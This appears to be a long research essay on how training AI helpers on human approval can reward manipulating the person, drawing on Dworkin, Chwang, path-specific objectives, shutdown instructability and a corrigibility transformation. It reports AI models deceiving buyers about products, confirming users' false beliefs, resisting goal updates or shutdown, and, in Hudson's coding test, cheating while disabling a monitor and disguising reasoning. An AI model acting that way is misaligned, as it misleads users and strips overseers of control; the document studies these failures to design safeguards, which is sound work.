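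They measured how well each buyer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, buyers' satisfaction rose but their real score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a buyer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the researchers trained it on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and real scores both rose, and in the same example the chatbot said that no product met the requirement.

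Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the chatbots apart when they rated them immediately. The difference appeared only once they knew what they had bought.

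The explanation concerns whose beliefs the rating depends on. Let $s$ be the facts about the products, $c$ Hugh's choice and $U(s,c)$ what that choice is really worth to him. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s,c)]$$

where $b$ is what Hugh believes after talking to Arthur. Arthur can raise this number by making Hugh too optimistic. A hindsight rating replaces $b$ with $p$, the beliefs of a world model that has not seen the conversation:

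$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\,[U(s,c)]$$

Arthur's words can't change $p$, so Arthur can raise this number only by helping Hugh choose better. If $p$ is wrong, the rating will be wrong too, but Arthur still gains nothing by misleading Hugh about the product.

The function $U$ is the same in both formulas, so the model assumes that Hugh's beliefs can change during the conversation but what he wants does not. The human study also kept goals fixed, because the researchers told each participant what to look for. The method is therefore close to informed present approval, in which Hugh keeps his values and learns the outcome. Its success is good evidence for giving raters more facts, but it doesn't show that developers can trust a rater whose values the chatbot has changed.

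Hindsight works best when the rater mainly cares about the result and can see it. In the shop, Hugh wants a suitable television and can tell from the result whether he got one. In the loan experiment in the MONA work, the designers also cared about the method. The model could reach a correct decision by using nationality, which they had forbidden, so rewarding the result also rewarded the forbidden method. This is why the hidden signals returned once the approval depended on the outcome.

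Even in the shop, the rater may not see enough, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating. If the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would not have found out, much like the users whom Williams and colleagues' model discouraged from booking. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the simulated rater all the hindsight information, which could reveal missed opportunities. But they acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time and many stages.

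### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

People sometimes act on a chatbot's advice and then return to the conversation to describe what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read them individually. One version of Claude filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical requests, and a stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's.

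The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred. Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The risk was much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one or more of these harms.

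Users usually asked for the help that put them at risk. Some wanted Claude to confirm that they were being followed, and it did so emphatically. Others asked it what to say to a romantic partner, sent the message it wrote and came back for another. A helper that aimed only to satisfy each request would have little reason to refuse.

For ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

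| Possible harm | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements that were not the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Some people who sent messages Claude had written regretted it immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

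These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that people like such conversations at first and dislike them once they have acted. The researchers often identified harmful actions and value judgements by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give lower ratings. People who sent the same kind of message and were pleased with the result might not have been counted, and those who regretted it but never told Claude would not have been. The study also did not compare the same person's ratings before and after acting. It establishes that some people come to regret following the advice, but not how often people who give a thumbs-up later regret it.

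The people who adopted false beliefs are more informative about later approval. Some of them confronted supposed conspirators, ended relationships or lost money, yet most said they still held the belief rather than expressing regret. Living through some of the consequences had not improved their judgement of the conversation, presumably because they interpreted what happened in light of the belief that Claude had confirmed. If a developer waited until people had acted and then trained on their ratings, this group's ratings would reward the replies that had misled them.

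Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer and then use to score a chatbot's replies during training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. Users' own ratings favoured such replies more clearly, but the preference model's scores did not discourage them.

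### The parent's wager

Philosophers were debating whether later approval can justify an action well before anyone used it to train an AI. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asks when it is right to restrict someone's freedom for their own good. He suggests that parents who do this are wagering that the child will eventually recognise the restriction as wise. The justification rests on what the child will come to welcome, which Dworkin calls "future-oriented consent".

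John Stuart Mill, whose views Dworkin examines, gave a reason to trust the judgement people make afterwards. Mill usually wanted to let people decide what was good for them, but he made an exception for irrevocable decisions about what will be best in the distant future. He thought a person's judgement deserved deference when it rested on actual experience, and much less when they formed it in advance and could not reverse it.

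Dworkin was wary of extending the parental argument to adults. Some philosophers had claimed that when we stop people from acting irrationally, we don't really oppose their will, because we do only what they would do if they were fully rational. Dworkin thought it better to admit that this is interference. The same warning applies to idealised approval, since a helper could overrule Hugh today by claiming to know what he would want after enough reflection.

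Dworkin thought that overriding a person's wishes was easier to justify when the person had actually consented to it in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him. His men may disregard his later pleas, even if he says he has changed his mind, because he wanted protection against that change. Alice similarly told her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. In both cases, the earlier judgement should prevail because the person foresaw how the later one would go wrong.

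### When an action produces its own approval

The wager is obviously flawed because a parent can influence its outcome. Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed a fuller theory based on people's actual consent, and critics attacked the idea that consent could come after the event. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers them. In the hardest case Chwang considers, a mad scientist seizes passers-by and brainwashes them into consenting to what was done to them. Their later approval may be sincere, but it can't justify the scientist's actions, because those actions produced it.

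Real cases are less clear. Members of a cult raise their children under strict rules and teach them values that will later lead them to approve of those rules. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with observing that ordinary parents do this too. They make a child practise good manners and also teach the child to value them, so the grown child's approval depends partly on the upbringing it is supposed to justify.

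Chwang's first repair is to treat the case as a change of mind and ask which of the person's opinions should count. If someone objected before the brainwashing and consents after it, the objection clearly deserves more weight. This works for Hugh, who would have rated the flattery 0.3 before it changed him, but not for the cult's children, who had no opinion before their upbringing began.

For those cases, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas stopping a pedestrian from stepping onto an unsafe bridge leaves it alone, and the pedestrian can decide afterwards whether the rescue was welcome. Chwang admits that the theory still has to explain which causes of approval are legitimate. This is a large gap for an AI that works through conversation. The users who came to believe in conspiracies asked questions and weighed what they took to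 be evidence, so they were reasoning throughout, but Claude had given them bad information to reason with.

Chwang also argues that these problems don't discredit later consent in particular. A scientist could just as easily brainwash people into consenting beforehand, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it helps less in designing an AI helper. A helper that maximises later approval would search for actions that produce it, and could find illegitimate ones far more often than a parent or a doctor would by accident.

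Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You may be glad that it happened and still demand that the prankster pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting to what someone did means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim against them for it. A thumbs-up doesn't separate consent from gratitude, because a user may press it when they like how things turned out but object to how the helper brought it about.

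Later judgements can also keep changing. Chwang discusses a question from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff about a person who becomes grateful for an intervention and then comes to regret it. A developer who wants to train on long-term satisfaction has to choose when to measure it, and different dates may favour different behaviour. An intervention can be justified without later consent. *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill from the Victorian Web, concludes that stopping someone at the unsafe bridge does not become wrong if that person condemns the rescuer for it.

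### What the judge learned and how the judge changed

A change in Hugh's rating can be divided into two parts:

$$R(H_1(a),a) - R(H_0,a) = \underbrace{R(H_0^{o(a)},a) - R(H_0,a)}_{\text{learning the outcome}} + \underbrace{R(H_1(a),a) - R(H_0^{o(a)},a)}_{\text{other changes in Hugh}}$$

The first part is how much his rating would change if he kept his original values and learned the true outcome. The second is whatever remains. The earlier examples divide cleanly:

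| Action | Total change | From learning the outcome | From other changes in Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise the draft bluntly | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Praise the draft | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Flatter Hugh until he stops checking | +0.65 | 0 | +0.65 |

A helper should learn from how new facts change a person's judgment, but a later rating combines that effect with any change the outcome has caused in the person. Hindsight simulation is meant to isolate the effect of the facts by giving them to the rater before the outcome has had time to change the rater.

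The second part can include new values and new mistakes. Telling people the facts before they rate would correct some of the mistakes but leave the new values in place. It would also work poorly on someone who has learned to treat every contrary fact as part of the conspiracy.

Some cases do not fit this division. Dworkin describes a driver who knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt but thinks fastening it is too much trouble. After a serious accident, the driver would probably admit that the trouble was not so great. Dworkin points out that this admission is partly a new evaluation, and that we are more reluctant to let others overrule us on evaluations than on facts. Yet the injured driver seems to understand something that the statistics did not convey. Dworkin also neglected to wear a seat belt, and put this down to knowing the risks without really feeling them. A simulated outcome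 might not have changed either driver's mind. In such cases, the experience that changes the judge also informs them, so discarding the later judgement would lose something valuable.

Later ratings are therefore most useful when a person wants the same thing throughout and the helper affects only whether they get it. A buyer can find out whether the television has the right resolution, and a traveller whether the ticket exists. Later ratings are least useful when the help has changed what the person wants or how they interpret events, as it did for Alice and the users with conspiracy theories. After a conversation about whether to leave a partner, a developer may not know whether the help had this effect. The person may be happier a year later because the advice was good, or because it led them to see the relationship in a way that makes the decision look right.

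## Affecting a person and aiming to affect a person

A choice can have effects that the chooser is not aiming for, even in a task as ordinary as writing letters. Zhu concludes that whatever selects among approved paths is optimising the human, but that does not follow merely from the fact that the selection affects the human.

Suppose Arthur drafts Hugh's letters, and its monthly score is the share of its text that Hugh sends unchanged. It can write in Hugh's own style or in stock phrases. At first, Hugh keeps 80% of the text written in his style and 70% of the stock text. But after a month of stock drafts, he is used to them and keeps 95% of their text.

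Hugh's change of taste is an effect of the stock drafts, whether or not anyone expected it. If Arthur can predict the change, it is a foreseen effect. The change also raises Arthur's score, but it would not if the score measured how quickly the letters went out.

Over two months, stock drafts earn 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65, while personal drafts earn 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. If Arthur maximises the total, it writes stock drafts because they change Hugh's taste. If his taste stayed the same, starting with stock drafts would earn at most 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, and Arthur would write personal ones.

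Now suppose Hugh keeps 85% of stock drafts from the start. His change of taste still raises Arthur's two-month score from 1.70 to 1.80. But Arthur would have written stock drafts without that change, because 1.70 is already higher than 1.60.

| Relation between the drafts and Hugh's taste | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Effect | Would his taste be different if Arthur had written other drafts? |
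| Foreseen effect | Does Arthur predict that difference? |
| Effect that raises the score | Would the score be lower if his taste had stayed the same? |
| Effect for whose sake Arthur's drafts were selected | Would other drafts have won if the change of taste had earned nothing? |

Foreseeing an effect is different from selecting for it. Arthur can foresee an effect that plays no part in its choice, and an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied can select drafts for an effect Arthur doesn't foresee. If a developer tries two letter-writers for two months and keeps the one that scores higher, the stock writer wins because it changed Hugh, even if it has no model of his taste.

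### What counts as optimisation power

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano said that the optimisation power an AI applies is what matters, not what the AI thinks it is doing. The developer's trial shows why this is a good standard. If Hugh asks the winning system why it uses stock phrases, it might sincerely answer that they are clear and polite, but it still beat its rival by changing him.

But the standard needs some way to measure optimisation power. One possible measure is how far the person ends up from where they would otherwise have been. Suppose the moves in the outlook model come from articles that Arthur recommends. By this measure, Arthur's habit of proposing +1 whenever the ratings tie is extremely powerful. Yet the habit doesn't respond to where Hugh goes, and Arthur would have kept recommending the same articles if they had moved him the other way.

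A better test seems to be whether the selection would have been different if the effect had been different. By this test, Arthur's habit does not aim at position 10. Arthur also does not aim at it when Hugh rates slightly partisan articles at 0.91 because he enjoys reading them. Arthur selects those articles for Hugh's enjoyment, and the change in Hugh's outlook is a side effect.

Zhu's last claim is therefore false as stated. Something has to settle every variable that approval leaves open, but it can be a habit, a prediction error or a rating of something else, none of which needs to depend on what happens to Hugh. The claim is true of a helper that settles those variables by comparing the people Hugh might become. Zhu was right to worry about a helper that breaks ties using its own model of what Hugh should value.

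Christiano's standard also can't forbid every action selected for its effect on a person. If Hugh asks for French lessons, Arthur should prefer the lesson that Hugh would expect to teach him the most. That puts optimisation pressure on Hugh, but at his request. The standard makes more sense as a rule about effects that the overseer hasn't asked for, particularly those that serve another purpose of the helper or its developer.

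### Drawing the incentive

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out where an agent could gain by changing something. A diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Special shapes mark the agent's decisions and its score. The letter-writing case needs three nodes:

$$\text{drafts} \to \text{Hugh's taste} \to \text{score} \qquad\qquad \text{drafts} \to \text{score}$$

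The direct arrow from the drafts to the score represents how well the drafts suit whatever taste Hugh has. The path through Hugh's taste represents what Arthur gains or loses by changing that taste.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses such diagrams to define an incentive to influence. Suppose Arthur follows its best policy, and we reset Hugh's taste to what it would have been under some other drafts, without changing the actual drafts. If that would change Arthur's expected score, Arthur has an incentive to control Hugh's taste. In the original example, the reset lowers the expected score from 1.65 to 1.50, so Arthur has this incentive.

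When an agent makes a single decision, this incentive is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision to the score through the variable in question. Whether such a path actually creates the incentive depends on the numbers.

The definition also finds an incentive when Hugh keeps 85% of stock drafts from the start, because resetting his taste would lower the score from 1.80 to 1.70. It therefore detects effects that raise the score even if they did not decide the choice. This is probably the right standard for a safety check, since a small change in the other numbers could make the effect decisive.

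In a diagram of later approval, a path runs from the action through $H_1(a)$ to the score. Present approval has no such path. Hugh rates the French lesson before he takes it, so the French he later knows can't affect the score. But Arthur still picks the lesson because of what Hugh expects to learn, and the diagram doesn't show that aim. Present approval therefore still allows Arthur to pursue changes that the judge wants.

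### Scoring as if the person had not changed

An AI can affect some scores by influencing the person it helps, and developers may not want to give those scores up. For example, a letter-writing company will want to know how much of its text customers keep over a year. Farquhar and colleagues propose leaving the effect of this influence out of the calculation, without removing the influence itself.

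They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers could try to reward the agent when the person holds the right beliefs, but there may be no acceptable way to rank beliefs. The researchers would rather give the agent no incentive to control those beliefs.

Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that results from action $a$, and let $Z_{\bar a}$ be its baseline, the state that would have resulted from a default action $\bar a$. An ordinary agent maximises

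$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)]$$

An agent with a path-specific objective maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

The action still counts for everything it does by other routes, but the calculation treats the person as if the default had happened. In Hugh's case, let the baseline be his present taste, and suppose that in the second month Arthur writes in whichever style he would keep more of:

| Drafts in the first month | First month | Second month, with his actual taste | Ordinary total | Second month, with his baseline taste | Path-specific total |
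|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Stock | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

Stock drafts score 0.05 higher than personal drafts on the ordinary total, but 0.10 lower on the path-specific total. Arthur can know exactly how stock drafts would change Hugh and still gain nothing from the change.

Several remedies already described are versions of this one. Decoupled approval, in which the agent carries out one action and asks about another, uses the agent's own policy as the default. Freezing a model of someone's preferences uses their present state as the baseline.

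Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still blocking the short route, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

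This second agent responds to the world as it finds it, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. This is useful in a letter-writer, because if Hugh starts a formal job and comes to prefer stock phrases, Arthur will use them. But the agent with the ice cream will also take the short route after knocking the person in by accident, and its score gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

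### What the objective leaves unrestrained

Suppose stock drafts suit Hugh slightly better from the start, so that he keeps 82% of them. Their path-specific total is then at least 0.82 + 0.80 = 1.62, which beats 1.60. So Arthur writes stock drafts, and Hugh's taste changes as before. Arthur would choose them even if they also made Hugh forget how to write his own letters, because that wouldn't change the total. The objective doesn't limit how far Hugh changes, or in which direction.

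The changes can also accumulate. If each month's baseline starts from Hugh's taste at the time, it includes the previous month's side effect. Other baselines would have different faults, but with any of them, removing the AI's incentive to influence Hugh would not limit how much it affects him.

Farquhar and colleagues found this in a simulation of content recommendation adapted from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives. Recommenders showed articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. Every so often, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers calculated these scores as if users' interests had followed a baseline.

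Users' interests then drifted more slowly than under ordinary scoring, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the drift did not stop. Even random recommendations caused some, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. Moving recommenders between groups of users, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had suggested, reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually made the recommendations more accurate and the drift greater.

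The researchers therefore say the method is safe only where the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But they say this could fail if the articles that most interest a person, given their present views, are the ones that radicalise them. A recommender would then radicalise people by serving their interests, with no incentive to change anyone, which gives the outlook model a realistic cause.

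The method would be difficult to use outside a simulation. Someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, measure them and predict how they would have developed under the default. Experiments alone are not enough to make that prediction beyond a single time step, so it also depends on further assumptions. A letter-writing company could observe Hugh's edits, but it would struggle to work out how his taste would have developed without Arthur.

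### Keeping the person able to say stop

Removing an incentive to influence someone can also remove an incentive to inform them. Suppose Arthur notices that a letter commits Hugh to a debt Hugh doesn't know about. Telling Hugh would change his beliefs, and he might then rewrite the letter or switch Arthur off. If Arthur's score excludes every effect that passes through Hugh's beliefs, Arthur gains nothing by either hiding the debt or mentioning it.

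Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find this fault in a proposal called causal indifference. A causally indifferent agent prepares for a shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes. Its objective is path-specific, with the human's instruction as the protected variable. This removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the instruction, but does not make it give the human the information needed to issue the right one.

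They therefore define a stronger property, shutdown instructability, by what happens and not by what the agent intends. Let $H=0$ mean that the human asks the system to shut down, and let $S=0$ mean that the system has shut down, along with any agents it created. $U$ is how good the result is for the human, with 0 as a neutral level, and $U_{S=0}$ is how good it would be if the system shut down. The system must meet three conditions:

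- **Obedience:** it always shuts down when asked, so $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the condition covers requests that the human would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting it continue has a lower expected $U$ than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

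Vigilance rules out deceiving Hugh into leaving a harmful system running. Caution covers the less obvious trick of a system making itself indispensable. If Arthur keeps the only copy of Hugh's address book, Hugh may be right not to switch Arthur off, however badly it behaves.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the human. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected value of at least 0. Suppose Arthur's continued help is worth 1 to Hugh half the time and −3 the other half, and stopping is worth 0. Hugh averages 0.5 if he can tell which case he is in, but −1 if he never notices the bad cases.

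They also prove a result about control when Hugh's values change and his instructions change with them. A system is non-obstructive if he would still do at least as well with it as he would by shutting it down. A system meets this condition for every change of values that leaves him vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

An agent called manipulate-invert shows why good outcomes are not enough, because its user gets the right outcome but has no control over it. The agent manipulates the user, then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it works out what the user values. But if the user simply wanted the agent to obey, the result would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting the agent down.

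The definition sets strict requirements for the decision to shut the system down, but it leaves room for the system to influence the person in other ways. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, unlike an agent that is corrigible in the 2015 sense, a shutdown-instructable system could still manipulate a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it did enough good to make continuing worthwhile. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

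Still, this is more than many definitions require. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simpler definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could delay shutdown by improperly influencing the decision, and that shutdown instructability rules this out.

The main difficulty is achieving vigilance and caution, because both are defined in terms of what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that maximises any chosen score subject to the three conditions, but applying it directly requires the human's true utility function. A developer who had that function could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human,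 or penalising actions that are hard to reverse. The theorems require vigilance to hold with certainty, which neither approximation guarantees.

### A goal that accepts correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the narrower aim of stopping an AI from resisting changes to its goal. The method turns almost any goal into a version that accepts updates, including shutdown, sent through designated channels such as an off button or a settings page.

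The construction begins by giving the AI a free way to refuse. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an earlier and less formal account, Hudson compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The AI then has no reason to spend effort on preventing a request, because it can simply decline. The new goal next gives each action the value it would have had if the AI had refused, whether or not it does refuse. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie:

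$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ and refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking the same action and accepting them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the long-run value of $a_0$ under the original goal $G$, and the bonus $\delta$ applies only when the AI accepts updates. The AI maximises this reward one step at a time, as in MONA, but it forecasts long-run value itself instead of using an overseer's forecast.

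Suppose Hugh is about to change Arthur's settings, and Arthur could talk him out of it at a cost of 1 point in lost work. With a bonus of 1, the values might be:

| What Arthur does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts as usual and refuses changes | 10 | 10 |
| Drafts as usual and accepts changes | 4 | 11 |
| Talks Hugh out of it and would refuse changes | 9 | 9 |
| Talks Hugh out of it and would accept changes | 9 | 10 |

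Arthur refuses under the original goal. If the designers only banned refusal, Arthur would talk Hugh out of asking, because 9 is more than 4. Under the transformed goal, Arthur works on the letters and accepts whatever Hugh decides.

Hudson proves that this works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself. The best actions under the transformed goal never depend on whether designated updates would take effect. Until someone requests an update, the AI also serves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The performance result assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever of the two goals the AI has.

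In one test, an agent in a grid had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown request. It could press a button to disable either tile, but only one tile was a designated channel. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown through the designated tile 89% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways, including one with a large reward for accepting, did so less than 10% of the time. When the designated tile was off, the transformed agent always reached its goal.

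In another test, agents gathered fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. An ordinary agent learned to refuse the update, and one that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting the update worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but it sometimes led the agent to pass up nearby ripe fruit to seek an update.

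Hudson also tested three language models on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating.

| Average across the three models | Told to pass without getting caught, and able to disable the monitor | Told to pursue the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
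| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

This is weaker evidence than the grid tests. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models not to disable the monitor, but to act as though they would, so the fall from 73.4% to 1.0% mostly shows that they followed an instruction. The cheating continued, which is expected because the transformation keeps the original goal and changes only how the AI responds to correction.

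A commenter on the earlier account objected that trained models may not pursue their reward. Hudson agreed that current models probably don't, but expected future ones to become more goal-directed, and argued that in the meantime the transformed rewards would consistently reinforce accepting updates. This is a reasonable answer for training, but it loses the theorem's guarantee, which applies only to an agent that optimises the transformed goal.

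After the transformation, Arthur no longer gains by changing Hugh to avoid designated updates. But if Arthur's original goal rewards it for changing Hugh's taste in letters, $Q_G$ includes that reward, and the transformed Arthur will pursue it just as hard. Similarly, Alice's assistant would let its designers switch it off, but until they did, it would keep soothing her into eating badly.

Even with the channel closed, Arthur can still end up preventing updates. If Arthur lost no points by talking Hugh out of new settings, doing so would tie with leaving him alone, at 11 points each. Hudson therefore advises developers to make interference with updates lower the score at least slightly, which is easier to arrange for a button than for a remark in conversation. An action chosen for other reasons can also prevent an update. If the stock letters make Hugh so comfortable that he never opens the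 settings page, he never corrects Arthur, even though Arthur has not resisted correction. Of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, the transformation secures only obedience, and Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the choice of the original goal.

### The infant in the wilderness

The instruction to keep an infant alive without optimising for any other effect on the child confused Zhu. A path-specific objective makes it precise. Suppose the child lives beside a river and has a 90% chance of surviving. Building a fence would raise this to 94%, and teaching the child to fear deep water would raise it to 97%, but the guardian has time for only one.

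A guardian who maximises the child's chance of survival teaches the fear, and so shapes the child's character as a means of keeping it alive. A guardian who is not allowed to do that calculates the chance of survival as if the child's character had followed its baseline. Teaching the fear doesn't improve the chance calculated this way, so this guardian builds the fence. Christiano was right that this instruction is coherent and that following it need not involve any hidden view about what sort of person the child should become.

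But the child is now three percentage points more likely to die, because the guardian would not use the best protection available. The fence might also cut the child off from the only people who could teach it to speak. The guardian may foresee this, and the calculation still gives 94%. Most people would call that negligent. Besides keeping a child alive, a guardian is responsible for its character and education, and can't meet that responsibility while declining to aim at them. Zhu's confusion makes sense, because the instruction leaves out most of what a guardian is responsible for.

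Hugh needs less looking after than an infant and can say which changes he wants, but he can't ask about a debt he has never heard of. To be corrigible in Christiano's broad sense, Arthur has to tell Hugh about the debt and word the explanation so that he understands it.

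## Why no course of action leaves the person unaffected

Arthur has to word the news about the debt somehow, and two accurate wordings can lead Hugh to do different things. Patients, too, can choose differently depending on whether they hear a survival rate or the equivalent death rate. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives the example of a risky procedure that can be described by saying either that 90% of patients are alive after five years or that 10% are dead.

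Suppose Hugh is considering such an operation and asks Arthur how risky it is. Of every 100 similar patients who go without it, 86 are alive after five years. Arthur knows Hugh well enough to predict what he will do after each of three true answers, and after no answer at all:

| Arthur's reply | What Hugh does |
|---|---|
| 90 in 100 patients are alive after five years | Has the operation |
| 10 in 100 patients are dead after five years | Declines it |
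| Both figures, with the same figures for patients who go without it | Postpones it and questions the surgeon |
| Silence | Takes the silence as bad news and declines |

The third answer tells Hugh the most and is probably the one he would want. But it changes what he does as much as the others do, and any reply Arthur could give would influence Hugh's decision.

### Armstrong's argument from the valet

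Armstrong's essay on the billionaire and his valet uses cases like this to argue that strong corrigibility depends on working out human values. Before asking about charities, the billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and sends the valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could sway him by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. Showing him a representative selection seems much better, and asking what he wants to judge the grandnephews on would be better still.

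Armstrong then complicates the case in two ways. In one version, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether a corrigible valet should coax him. In the other, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he imagines he used to be.

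Listing forbidden methods, such as tricks, threats and emotional abuse, would not let designers avoid such questions, because no list would be complete. Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid those methods, but an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation would not need them. Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, meaning what the person ends up doing, believing and valuing, compared with some idealised version of these. The AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, but even then it would have done most of the work of establishing human values, and Armstrong asks why it should not simply act on them.

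Christiano replied that designers can also ask what the AI is trying to achieve. If asked whether he wanted his AI to choose actions that would make him value something without his knowing, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI about its purpose. If it admitted trying to change his beliefs, he would tell it to stop, and it would. If it gave a misleading answer, a few related questions would probably expose an inconsistency, unless the AI had prepared an elaborate set of lies. He hoped that such tests could separate corrigible AIs from deceptive ones without leaving unclear cases in between.

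Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than earlier ones, but noted that true answers can easily mislead. The valet could say, if asked about its purpose, that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could, and "that wouldn't even be a lie". The test also helps little with the charity lessons, where the AI has to work out the billionaire's preferences.

Shah thought even that case could be settled by looking at the AI's motives. An AI that steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because such charities are easier for it to compare. Dai's honest but slightly biased adviser is a harder case, because it has no hidden purpose for Christiano's test to detect.

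Christiano and Shah seem right that Armstrong moves too quickly from methods to outcomes, because a designer can restrict an AI's reasons for choosing a reply without specifying what the person should end up believing. But the AI still needs a good reason for the reply it chooses. To choose among the three answers about the operation, Arthur needs to know something about what Hugh values, such as whether he would rather have the full figures or be spared them. That is much less than a complete theory of human values, though larger decisions could require one.

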